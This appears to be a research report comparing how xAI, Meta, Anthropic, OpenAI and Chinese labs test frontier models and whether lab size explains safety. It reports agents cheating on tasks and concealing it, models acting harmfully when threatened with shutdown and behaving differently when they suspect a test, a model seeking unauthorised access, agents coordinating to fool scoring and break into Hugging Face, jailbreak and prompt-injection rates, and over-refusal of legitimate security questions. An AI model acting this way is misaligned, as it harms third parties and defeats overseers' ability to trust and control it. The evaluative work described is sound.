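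In February, former employees told The Verge that safety at xAI was a "dead org." One blamed Musk, alleging that he was actively trying to make Grok more "unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. The former employees spoke anonymously and may have been angry with the company. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job.

The public evidence supports part of the former employees' account. In the image scandal, xAI had just let a harmful feature run for weeks, and safety staff had indeed left. But "zero safety" doesn't fairly describe the company by the summer of 2026. By then, SpaceXAI had built new tests for hacking and biology, translated harmful prompts into five languages and made its model more resistant to many jailbreaks. The company hasn't published how many people do this work, so outsiders can't tell whether it has rebuilt a proper team or relies on a few engineers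 with a lot of compute.

### xAI and the six conditions

xAI doesn't meet all six conditions for adequate practice, although it came closer in 2026 than in 2025:

1. **Finishing tests before the decision: not shown.** SpaceXAI doesn't give the dates of its tests. Its corrections to the Grok 4.6 card mean that it probably approved the model with some wrong results in hand.
2. **Testing the safeguards on the released version: mostly met.** SpaceXAI tested the final versions of Grok 4.5 and 4.6 with their normal safeguards. It would have to repeat the tests when it adds a model to X, where the instructions and filters can differ.
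3. **A named person or body with the power to stop a release: not met.** The framework's "risk owners" don't clearly have this power. Musk presumably does, but he also sets the release schedule.
4. **Publishing the results at release: partly met.** The company includes unfavourable results, but its cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 came after launch, as did the card for the Grok 4.20 beta.
5. **Outside checks: partly met.** SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without restrictions, and they confirmed its findings on hacking ability. It didn't name them or publish their reports. LatchBio did publish its own analysis, but only of biology.
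6. **Monitoring, with the power to restrict or withdraw the model: partly met.** xAI watches Grok's public answers and says it may shut down a system in an emergency. It ended the extremist posts within a day, but took about two weeks to block the editing of real people's photographs.

More computing power would do little to fix these shortcomings. Naming a decision-maker, publishing a finished model card on launch day and switching off a harmful feature require few people and hardly any computing power. They depend mainly on whether the company's leaders are willing to delay a product or limit what it can do.

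## How has Meta's new AI lab tested its models?

Meta Superintelligence Labs tests its main models in detail and has published most of its safety reports on launch day. The tests show that the lab released its first model, Muse Spark, with serious weaknesses and had fixed most of them three months later.

### Releases and reports

| Release | Date | Safety report | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April | Full |
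| Muse Spark Contemplating | June 2026 | 3 June | Partial |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July | Nearly full |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Model card linked at launch | New assessment, at least for chemistry and biology |
| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Evaluation report linked at launch | Unclear from the launch post |

Meta published the full test results for the lab's first model in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, 20 days after the launch. Its launch announcement had summarised some of them, which may have satisfied California's SB 53, since the law requires only summaries by release day. But until the report came out, outsiders couldn't check the details, even though the model was already running Meta's AI assistant.

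The three main models (Muse Spark, 1.1 and Wonder) came about three months apart, which gave testers much more time than a monthly schedule would, but Meta released others in between. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on a price-comparison site, lists Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the card for a smaller model from August, briefly summarizes that model's catastrophic risks. With Wonder, that makes four models in the 95 days after Muse Spark 1.1, or one about every three and a half weeks.

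### What the framework requires

Meta introduced the current version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework on the day it launched Muse Spark. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, the company promised to test models before and after adding safeguards.

The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. If Meta rates a model "high risk" without safeguards, it can release the model once safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

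Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but Meta sends every report to its internal governance staff, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang. Wang also approves releases, so he would receive any complaint about a rushed release he had approved.

There is no fixed list of tests. Testers choose them according to what a model can do, which is sensible but lets a lab in a hurry choose fewer. The rules on when a new report is due are better. Any new model trained from scratch needs one, as does any update that crosses a risk threshold or makes a model materially more capable in a dangerous field. A large increase in training compute also requires a new report. Meta measures that increase from the last model that had a report, so many small updates can't add up to a large increase without a new one.

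Meta must also make a preliminary assessment of a more capable model before testing it on a small share of its users. This matters more at Meta than at most labs, because 1% of a product's billions of users is tens of millions of people.

### A partial test for Contemplating

In Contemplating mode, several copies of Muse Spark work together on a hard problem and use much more compute to answer it. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) says the lab ran only a "targeted subset" of its tests, choosing those whose results better reasoning was most likely to affect.

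In the partial test, the share of dangerous biology requests that the system failed to refuse rose from 2.0% to 4.6%, and its honesty score on the MASK test fell from 89.1% to 82.5%. Meta considered both results acceptable and released the mode.

Meta did not repeat its practical hacking tests for the new Contemplating mode. It reasoned that the mode worked only in a chat window, where users could not connect it to hacking tools. It also judged that the mode would not help much with attacks "for a given token budget", meaning for the same amount of generated text. That condition is odd, because the purpose of Contemplating is to use a bigger budget.

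Later evidence suggests that Meta was probably right anyway. In Meta's tests, the first Muse Spark's score on a set of hacking exercises stopped improving once its answers reached about 300,000 tokens (fragments of words), so more compute alone would not have made that model much better at hacking. But Meta published this result in July, and a quick run of the same exercises in June would have been stronger evidence than an argument about the chat window.

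### What the tests of Muse Spark 1.1 found

Muse Spark 1.1 needed a much fuller test because Meta was also opening it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. The lab tested up to three versions of the model:

- A "helpful-only" version, without refusal training, showed what the model could do if nothing held it back.
- The ordinary model, trained to refuse but without outside filters, showed how well that training worked.
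- The complete system, with the filters that customers would get, showed how the safeguards worked together.

In biology, the helpful-only version did somewhat better than its predecessor. Its score for practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens rose from 55.7% to 61.9%, and its average for using biological design software rose from 39.2 to 55.2 out of 100. Meta kept the high-risk rating it had given the first Muse Spark in this area. Meta seems to have relied on earlier results for some of the most specialised biology tests.

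The larger change was in hacking. On Cybench, a public set of 40 exercises, the model solved 92.9% on the first try, up from 65.4% for version 1.0. With ten tries it reached 97%, above the 75% threshold for harder tests in Meta's framework.

It did much worse on those. It reproduced 59% of 1,507 known flaws in real software, but it turned only five of 869 flaws into working attacks within two hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol managed 216. In ten simulated attacks on whole networks, with 20 attempts at each, it succeeded only once. Meta concluded that it could not rule out high risk and treated the model as if it had reached that level. This was cautious, since a lab could have cited the 864 failures to justify a lower rating.

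Meta had also decided earlier to look more closely at a model's ability to speed up AI research if it solved more than half of a set of hard programming tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 24 of 42, so Meta tested it further, as planned. The model beat published expert results on seven of 20 research tasks, but Meta judged it too unreliable to automate research.

### The safeguards and their cost

Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added filters and monitored accounts for repeated attempts at misuse. The complete system refused 97.7% of dangerous biology requests in English, and 96.8% when testers used a set of known jailbreaks. Both figures are well above the 80% and 40% given as examples in Meta's framework.

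The filters also helped against hacking requests. In one test, software that attacked over conversations of up to ten turns succeeded 11.2% of the time against the model alone and 6.9% against the complete system. Meta acknowledges that jailbreaks that work on almost any request remain unsolved.

This caution also led the complete system to refuse 11.7% of legitimate questions about computer security, compared with 2.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Many such questions would come from people trying to protect a network.

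Meta reports this result carelessly. The report's summary gives the false refusal rate as 5.7%, but a later chart shows 10.1% without filters and 11.7% with them, even though the rivals' figures are the same in both places. The text also describes the model as more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.5 on a test where the chart shows both at 0.5%. Neither mistake changes the decision to release, but someone who read only the summary would underestimate how often the model refuses harmless requests.

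Before the public launch, Meta gave the model to a small group of outside users. In its account of the launch decision, Meta doesn't say how many users there were, how long they had the model or what result would have stopped the launch, so it's hard to tell how much this stage contributed.

### From version 1.0 to 1.1

Muse Spark 1.1 was far harder to misuse than version 1.0. The first three results below come from Meta's own tests, and the others from tests run by Scale AI and by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Lower figures are better.

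| Test | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2: harmful requests answered | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo: hidden instructions obeyed | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Agentic misalignment: harmful actions | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Scale AI's FORTRESS: average risk score | 20.2% | 12.3% |
| Gray Swan: targets reached with one attack | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| Gray Swan: targets reached with 100 attacks | 66.6% | 23.8% |

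StrongREJECT v2 is Meta's extension of a public jailbreak test, with 202 kinds of forbidden request, such as help with stealing a car. Testers first ask directly, then try simple tricks, then complicated ones, and finally have another model try to persuade the target over several turns, stopping as soon as something works. Version 1.0 of Meta's model complied with about 51 of the 202 requests, and version 1.1 complied with one.

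After April, Meta improved its automatic judge to remove false alarms, which lowered the figures for version 1.0. The two figures in the table can therefore be compared with each other, but not with those in the April report. Some of the 202 requests are also less dangerous than others. Meta gives the examples of fiction and misleading text, where the harm depends on context.

AgentDojo tests whether AI agents resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise some messages, one of which contains an order to transfer money. Meta paired ordinary tasks with malicious ones in 949 combinations and used software that refined the attack after each failure. When the attacker had five attempts, the success rate fell from 33.8% against version 1.0 to 2.5% against version 1.1.

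The improvement was smaller in a test of the attacks programmers are most exposed to. Meta hid instructions in the documentation of real software projects and counted an attack as successful if the agent gave away a secret key. Attacks on version 1.1 succeeded on the first attempt in 24.2% of cases and within five attempts in 68.2%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 1.5% and 8.3%. Meta ran this test without outside defences and advises developers to add their own, such as blocking the agent from sending data out. This leaves an important part of the safety work to customers, some of whom won't do it.

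The agentic misalignment test puts the model in charge of a task and gives it a reason to do harm, such as a plan to replace it or shut it down. Version 1.0 took a harmful action in nearly half of the runs, and version 1.1 did so in about one in 90.

This is the least certain of the improvements, because version 1.1 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 79% of runs, and it behaved differently in those runs. Meta says that "even when aware" the model acted harmfully only about 4% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.1% rate for all runs, because 4% of 79% is already 3.2%. The 4% more likely describes the runs in which the model did not mention a test. If so, 4% is a better estimate than 1.1% of how often the model would act harmfully in real use, and it is still less than a tenth of version 1.0's rate.

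The first Muse Spark had this problem too. Apollo Research tested a nearly finished copy and found the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had observed. In its own tests, Meta found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. Tests of dangerous abilities seem more reliable, since version 1.1's outputs mentioned being tested in only 2.2% of them.

### Did releasing quickly make Muse Spark safer?

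Meta fixed these faults in 92 days. If it had released one model a year, people might have used the weaker version until April 2027. Outside tests confirm the improvement, but Scale AI's result fell by only 39%, while Meta's own jailbreak figure fell by 98%. Meta's engineers could train the model against attacks like those in their own tests, so Scale AI's result is probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

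But frequent releases don't explain why version 1.0 was released with those faults. Meta tested the model before launch and very likely knew that it was easy to jailbreak. Meta's framework allowed the release because it covers only catastrophic risks, and most of the 202 forbidden requests are for lesser crimes. Meta could have delayed the launch for one more round of training.

The public version of Muse Spark 1.0 was a chat assistant that could not use tools on a customer's behalf, so the dangers found in the prompt injection and misalignment tests were still mostly hypothetical. Meta was right to fix these faults before it let developers connect the model to tools. The jailbreak weakness is harder to excuse because it affected ordinary chat from the first day. However, Meta tested for it without the filters in its products, so jailbreaks probably succeeded less often in actual use.

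Meta had rated version 1.0's hacking risk moderate or lower even without safeguards, but it couldn't give its quick successor, version 1.1, the same rating. The new model was much harder to misuse but could do more damage if someone succeeded. A lab could release safety fixes as soon as they are ready and hold back new abilities until it has tested them.

### The incident in August, Muse Wonder and Muse Ember

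In August 2026, a month after the release of Muse Spark 1.1, Meta faced questions from Congress about a model that had sought unauthorised access during an evaluation. A letter published by Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office (U.S. Senate, 2026) includes questions about whether the task could be solved as designed and whether Meta had told the model not to get around the rules. These are good questions because a model with an impossible task and no clear limits has a strong incentive to seek access it wasn't given. The framework requires Meta to update a model's safety report after a major incident.

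The same problem matters for Muse Wonder, Meta's next main model. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes training the model to keep working towards difficult goals by trying other approaches and "working through blockers". Meta also wants it to check with the user before important actions. An agent trained this way may treat a security limit as another obstacle to get past, so testing for this behaviour is more important for Wonder than it was for a chat assistant. Wonder also remembers personal details between conversations, so an attacker could steal more through a successful prompt injection.

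According to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the model card shows that Meta again could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would pose a high risk in chemistry and biology. Meta added filters and other measures before release and kept the weights private. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers the protections for agents.

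Wonder was close to the frontier. Its stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's general index, two points below Claude Opus 5.5. Meta built it on a larger base model than the Muse Spark series used, so results from that series were a poor substitute for new tests.

Muse Ember, released four weeks later, scored 36 on the same index, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), so a shorter test of its biology and hacking skills could be reasonable. But Meta sells Ember cheaply for work that agents repeat all day, such as using tools and reading long documents. Prompt injection is most likely in this kind of work, so a small model like Ember needs to be tested for it as much as a large one does.

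### Who does the testing?

Most of the published results come from Meta's own staff, who choose the tests, run them and interpret the scores. Outsiders have some reason to be careful with these results. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2025 Meta faced accusations of manipulating an earlier model's test results, which a former executive denied. The accusations predate the new lab, which has since published many results in which its models did worse than their rivals.

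Outsiders have helped test the models. In *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular describes its own tests of the first model. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta also used PropensityBench, which researchers at the university and Scale AI built to test behaviour in high-stakes situations. Gray Swan's tests of version 1.1 are especially useful because the company kept its attacks private. Scale AI is less independent because Wang founded it.

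The lab also depends heavily on the rest of Meta. Its preparedness and alignment staff wrote the safety reports with an AI security team, and legal, policy, risk and compliance staff took part in the review. Meta brought in biosecurity consultants from four organisations, including Deloitte and SecureBio, for the Contemplating tests. The report on version 1.1 is more than 110 pages long. The few dozen researchers in TBD Lab could not have done all this while building the next model.

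### Meta and the six conditions

Meta at least partly meets most of the conditions for adequate practice. It is strongest on testing and weakest on independent checks and evidence of what happens after release.

| Condition | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes planned tests before deciding | Mostly met | Meta reports tests before release for Muse Spark 1.1, but left out hacking tests for Contemplating |
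| Tests safeguards on the released version | Mostly met | It tested the complete 1.1 system against biology and hacking requests, but tested prompt injection without filters |
| A named person can stop a release | Met | The Chief AI Officer has this power, though he also builds the models |
| Publishes results at release | Mostly met | The first full report came 20 days late; the report on 1.1 came out on launch day and includes bad results |
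| Outsiders check some of the work | Partly met | Several companies ran tests, but Meta alone judged the overall risk |
| Monitors the model and can restrict it | Partly shown | Meta describes account monitoring and keeps its main models' weights private, but gives little evidence of how well the monitoring works |

Meta has promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The auditor could improve the last two results, but would need to see the monitoring records and the evidence behind Wang's decisions, as well as the test scores that Meta already publishes.

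## Do larger labs have better safety practice?

Larger labs don't reliably have better safety practice. Meta's lab, which is part of a large company, came closer to meeting the six conditions than xAI did, but the two differ in too many other ways to show that size was the reason. In comparisons of more developers, the best-rated ones all have large staffs today, but some of the world's biggest companies rate about as badly as xAI, and Anthropic was already ahead of its rivals when it was much smaller.

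### Ratings of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets perfectly. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

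| Company | Overall | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |

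Five of these companies or their parents have more than 30,000 employees: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Their average score is 18.6%, and the average for the other seven is 19.4%. Size therefore made almost no difference to the average, although the smaller companies varied far more, from 8% to 34%. (G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, had help from SaferAI in writing its framework.)

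Size may matter more for whether a company publishes a framework at all. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit but had published none. All six are smaller than the five giants, and scoring each as zero would lower the smaller companies' average to about 10%.

Magic, an American coding start-up, comes closest to being a small lab with abundant computing power. In August 2024 it said it had 23 people and 8,000 H100 chips, or about 350 chips per person. Its low score is a discouraging sign, though it is only one company and has never released a widely used frontier model.

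xAI matched Google DeepMind exactly on identifying risks (22%) and analysing them (21%), but had the lowest score of all on reducing them. Meta and xAI were also the best of the twelve at describing how a disaster might happen. A few experts can write such scenarios in weeks, and the scenarios commit the company to very little, whereas a firm promise about safeguards might delay a launch. xAI had put specific limits on dangerous capabilities in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests.

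A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Rivals have already published the wording, so a company could copy it without a large staff, though it might need one to keep the promises.

These scores measure promises, and a company can score well and then break them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a system card. A company can also get credit for setting a limit so high that no model reaches it. The scores are partly out of date too, because Anthropic, Meta and xAI have revised their frameworks since the researchers assessed them.

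### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators, including published tests, independent benchmark results, whistleblower protection and incident handling. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades into a score out of 4.3.

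| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
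| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Larger AI developers generally do better here, with clear exceptions. Alibaba, which has more than 100,000 employees, got a D-. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions, even though it became part of a much larger company in that time. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain part of that fall.

The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or any procedure linking a bad test result to the decision to release a model. The panel made this finding before the fuller model cards of July and August 2026, so xAI might do somewhat better today. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because its new framework described threats in more detail.

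The index also rewards openness towards the institute. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could run excellent tests and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. Two indicators out of 37 can't account for the gap between a C+ and an F, but a company that publishes little and ignores surveys also gives the experts less evidence to credit in other areas.

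Both ratings therefore depend largely on what companies publish. This may favour large companies, because they have lawyers and policy staff to write documents and answer questionnaires. A small lab with good safety practices but few published documents would score lower than its practices deserve.

The highest-rated companies have also been weakening their promises, despite having more staff. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened or dropped commitments to pause development.

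### How often do their agents cheat?

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, because a company can't improve its result by writing a better policy. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, the security company that also tested Meta's models, launched a public record of its safety tests. One test, described on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

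An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios, repeated them, and averaged the share of runs in which it cheated:

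| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differed widely between models from the same company, which is evidence against company size explaining safety. Google made both Neon and 3.8 Flash with much the same staff and resources, but 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Neon, and more than Grok 4.7. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Fable 5.2. The way a developer trains a particular model evidently matters a great deal, and the newer models generally did better.

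Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world and makes the chips that other labs want, yet its open model was among the worst at both cheating and resisting hidden instructions. Attackers who made 15 different attempts had a 94.3% chance of taking control of an agent built on it, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google had the best results on that test, with a 2.3% chance of its Gemini 4 Argon giving way, though a company that does well on one kind of safety can do poorly on another.

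Small differences in the cheating table could be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the plausible range was 1.2% to 7.8%. The differences between Astra and Grok 4.7, and between Google's highest- and lowest-scoring models, are far too large to be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that Fable 5.2 may have recognised some of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests. If so, the 4.1% figure understates the rate in real use. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when the prompt called the task a benchmark.

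Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a good reason for someone else to confirm OpenAI's first place.

Tests by the British government suggest that no lab has solved the problem of cheating by AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute considers its figures lower bounds because the software it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

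### Anthropic when it was small

Anthropic's early years are the best evidence that a fairly small lab can have good safety practice for its time. The New York Times put its staff at about 160 in July 2023. In November 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the company had grown from about 300 to 800 people earlier that year and had since reached 900 or 950. Google, by comparison, had more than 180,000 employees.

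In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of danger based on the safety levels for biological laboratories. For each level, the company described the abilities that would put a model there and the safeguards the model would need. It also promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. OpenAI published its first framework about three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind about eight months after Anthropic.

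Anthropic also documented its models on launch day. The model card for Claude 2, from July 2023, covered honesty, bias and harmful requests. The card for Claude 3, from March 2024, added tests of biology, hacking and the ability to act without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days later than its policy required, a minor breach that outsiders would probably not have discovered otherwise.

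The Future of Life Institute's first safety index, published in late 2024, gave its highest grade, a C, to Anthropic. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a post on a forum for AI developers. Anthropic scored higher than two companies that had many times its staff and more computing power.

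However, Anthropic released a new main model about every three or four months in this period, a slower pace than xAI's, so its testers had far more time than they would at a lab with monthly releases. The models were also much less capable than today's. Claude 3 could not work alone on a computer for hours, and a developer today has to test for dangers that barely existed then. And even 160 people is about three times the size of TBD Lab.

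Anthropic stood out because its founders, most of whom had left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, started the company largely to put more emphasis on safety. A lab of the same size whose founders cared mainly about speed would probably have used its staff's time differently. Growth also did not strengthen all of Anthropic's commitments. In February 2026, when it was far larger, the company weakened its promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute wants it to reverse that change.

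### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers, are closer to the small lab in staff size but have much less compute than xAI or Meta. DeepSeek had fewer than 200 staff in early 2025, according to press reports. It reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips, about 2% as many as xAI had in its first cluster, though it had other chips too.

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

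DeepSeek's own safety results are compatible with the American government's evaluation, though the government is not a neutral judge of Chinese AI and used the evaluation to promote American models. In the material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek rated the model's basic safety as moderate, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o, and acknowledged that jailbreaks made it much less safe. DeepSeek relies on extra filters in its own products, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

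Moonshot's results are also poor. InternetUA reports that its open model was among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test, and that 15 attacks had a 64.7% chance of taking over an agent built on its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, all four open models in that test, with rates from 16.6% to 44.1%, did better than Grok 4.7, whose developer has far more computing power than Moonshot.

Staff numbers alone don't explain these results. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, work under Chinese rules that emphasize political content more than catastrophic risks, and have had fewer chips than their competitors. Using those chips to test their own models by attacking them would leave fewer for building the next one. A lab with abundant computing power couldn't cite a chip shortage as a reason to test less.

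### The break-in at Hugging Face

A large, well-rated developer can still suffer a very serious failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, days after the company ranked first of nine on risk assessment in the safety index published early that month. OpenAI had thousands of employees, a detailed framework and years of experience with outside testers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how agents in an OpenAI test came to attack Hugging Face. On 8 July, OpenAI started a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible. Within hours, agents had found a way to communicate, and they began looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than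 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents in the three days between the first messages and the attack. More testers might have noticed the faulty tasks or the unexpected messages, but only if someone had been assigned to monitor those runs. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards that it believes would have prevented the attack. These were decisions about how to run a test, and a bigger safety department would not necessarily have decided differently.

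A small lab with abundant compute could make the same mistake, because starting tens of thousands of agents takes chips but hardly any people. Understanding what the agents did is much harder. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long records of individual agents, and had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. In a lab of 50, the people who would have to investigate such an incident are also building the next model.

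*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had broken into companies from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. The two top-rated companies in the index had therefore both lost control of agents. They may report such incidents partly because they run more agents than other companies do, or because they investigate and disclose more, since a company that doesn't look for incidents will report none.

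### What explains the differences?

Size, compute, leadership, law, customers and age could each explain some of these differences, and none explains all of them.

A larger lab can probably handle more work, such as writing a 110-page safety report or keeping people on call. But size doesn't explain why Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks scored about half as high as Anthropic's, or why two Google models behaved so differently.

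**Compute** explains even less. xAI has an enormous amount and DeepSeek much less, and both got an F.

**Leadership** fits more of the evidence. Anthropic's founders wanted a detailed safety policy and published one early, while xAI's leaders allowed a harmful image feature to run for weeks. But outsiders mostly judge leaders' priorities by what their companies do, so using those priorities to explain the companies' behaviour is circular. Leaders' public statements are not a reliable alternative. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same month.

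**Law** can't explain the gap between American companies, since California's rules apply to Anthropic, Meta and xAI alike. Mistral, a French company, ranked last despite European law. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, so the law had had little time to affect these ratings. xAI's updated framework and more punctual model cards suggest that it may be having more effect now.

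**Customers** may push in the same direction. A business that gives an agent access to its email has a strong reason to ask about hidden instructions. Kolter hopes that public results will make developers compete on safety. So far there is little evidence of how many customers choose a model for this reason, and Mistral, which also sells to businesses, came last.

**Age** correlates with grades in the 2026 index, but it doesn't explain why two labs of about the same age published very different safety policies. The three companies that failed the index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, and the other six are older. If grades were unrelated to age, the three youngest of the nine companies would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the bottom three places. But Anthropic was less than three years old when it published its policy in 2023, and xAI was about the same age when it published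 a much weaker one in 2025, even though it could have copied several rivals' frameworks.

With so few companies, an explanation such as age can also fit well by luck. If we tried 20 unrelated explanations, each with a one-in-84 chance of fitting this well by luck, there would be about a 21% chance that at least one did. There are six explanations here, and each can be measured in several ways. For example, size could mean the number of researchers at a lab, the number of safety staff or the parent company's whole workforce.

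A statistical model that separated the six explanations would have to estimate at least seven numbers, one for each explanation and one for the baseline. Nine companies provide only two more observations than that, so almost any set of grades would seem to fit. The explanations also overlap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have large staffs, a lot of compute, many business customers and a long interest in safety, so their grades can't be used to tell which of these matters most. Adding companies would help only if they combined these traits differently, such as a large lab with careless leaders or several small labs with careful leaders and plenty of chips.

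Following one company over time is more useful, because some of these factors stay nearly constant. OpenAI's staff can't have changed much between July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and November, when it released the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. In between, it paused some training, tightened its requirements and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results. Its managers were facing questions from Congress and the public about the break-in, so outside pressure may have contributed as much to the improvement as their own priorities did.
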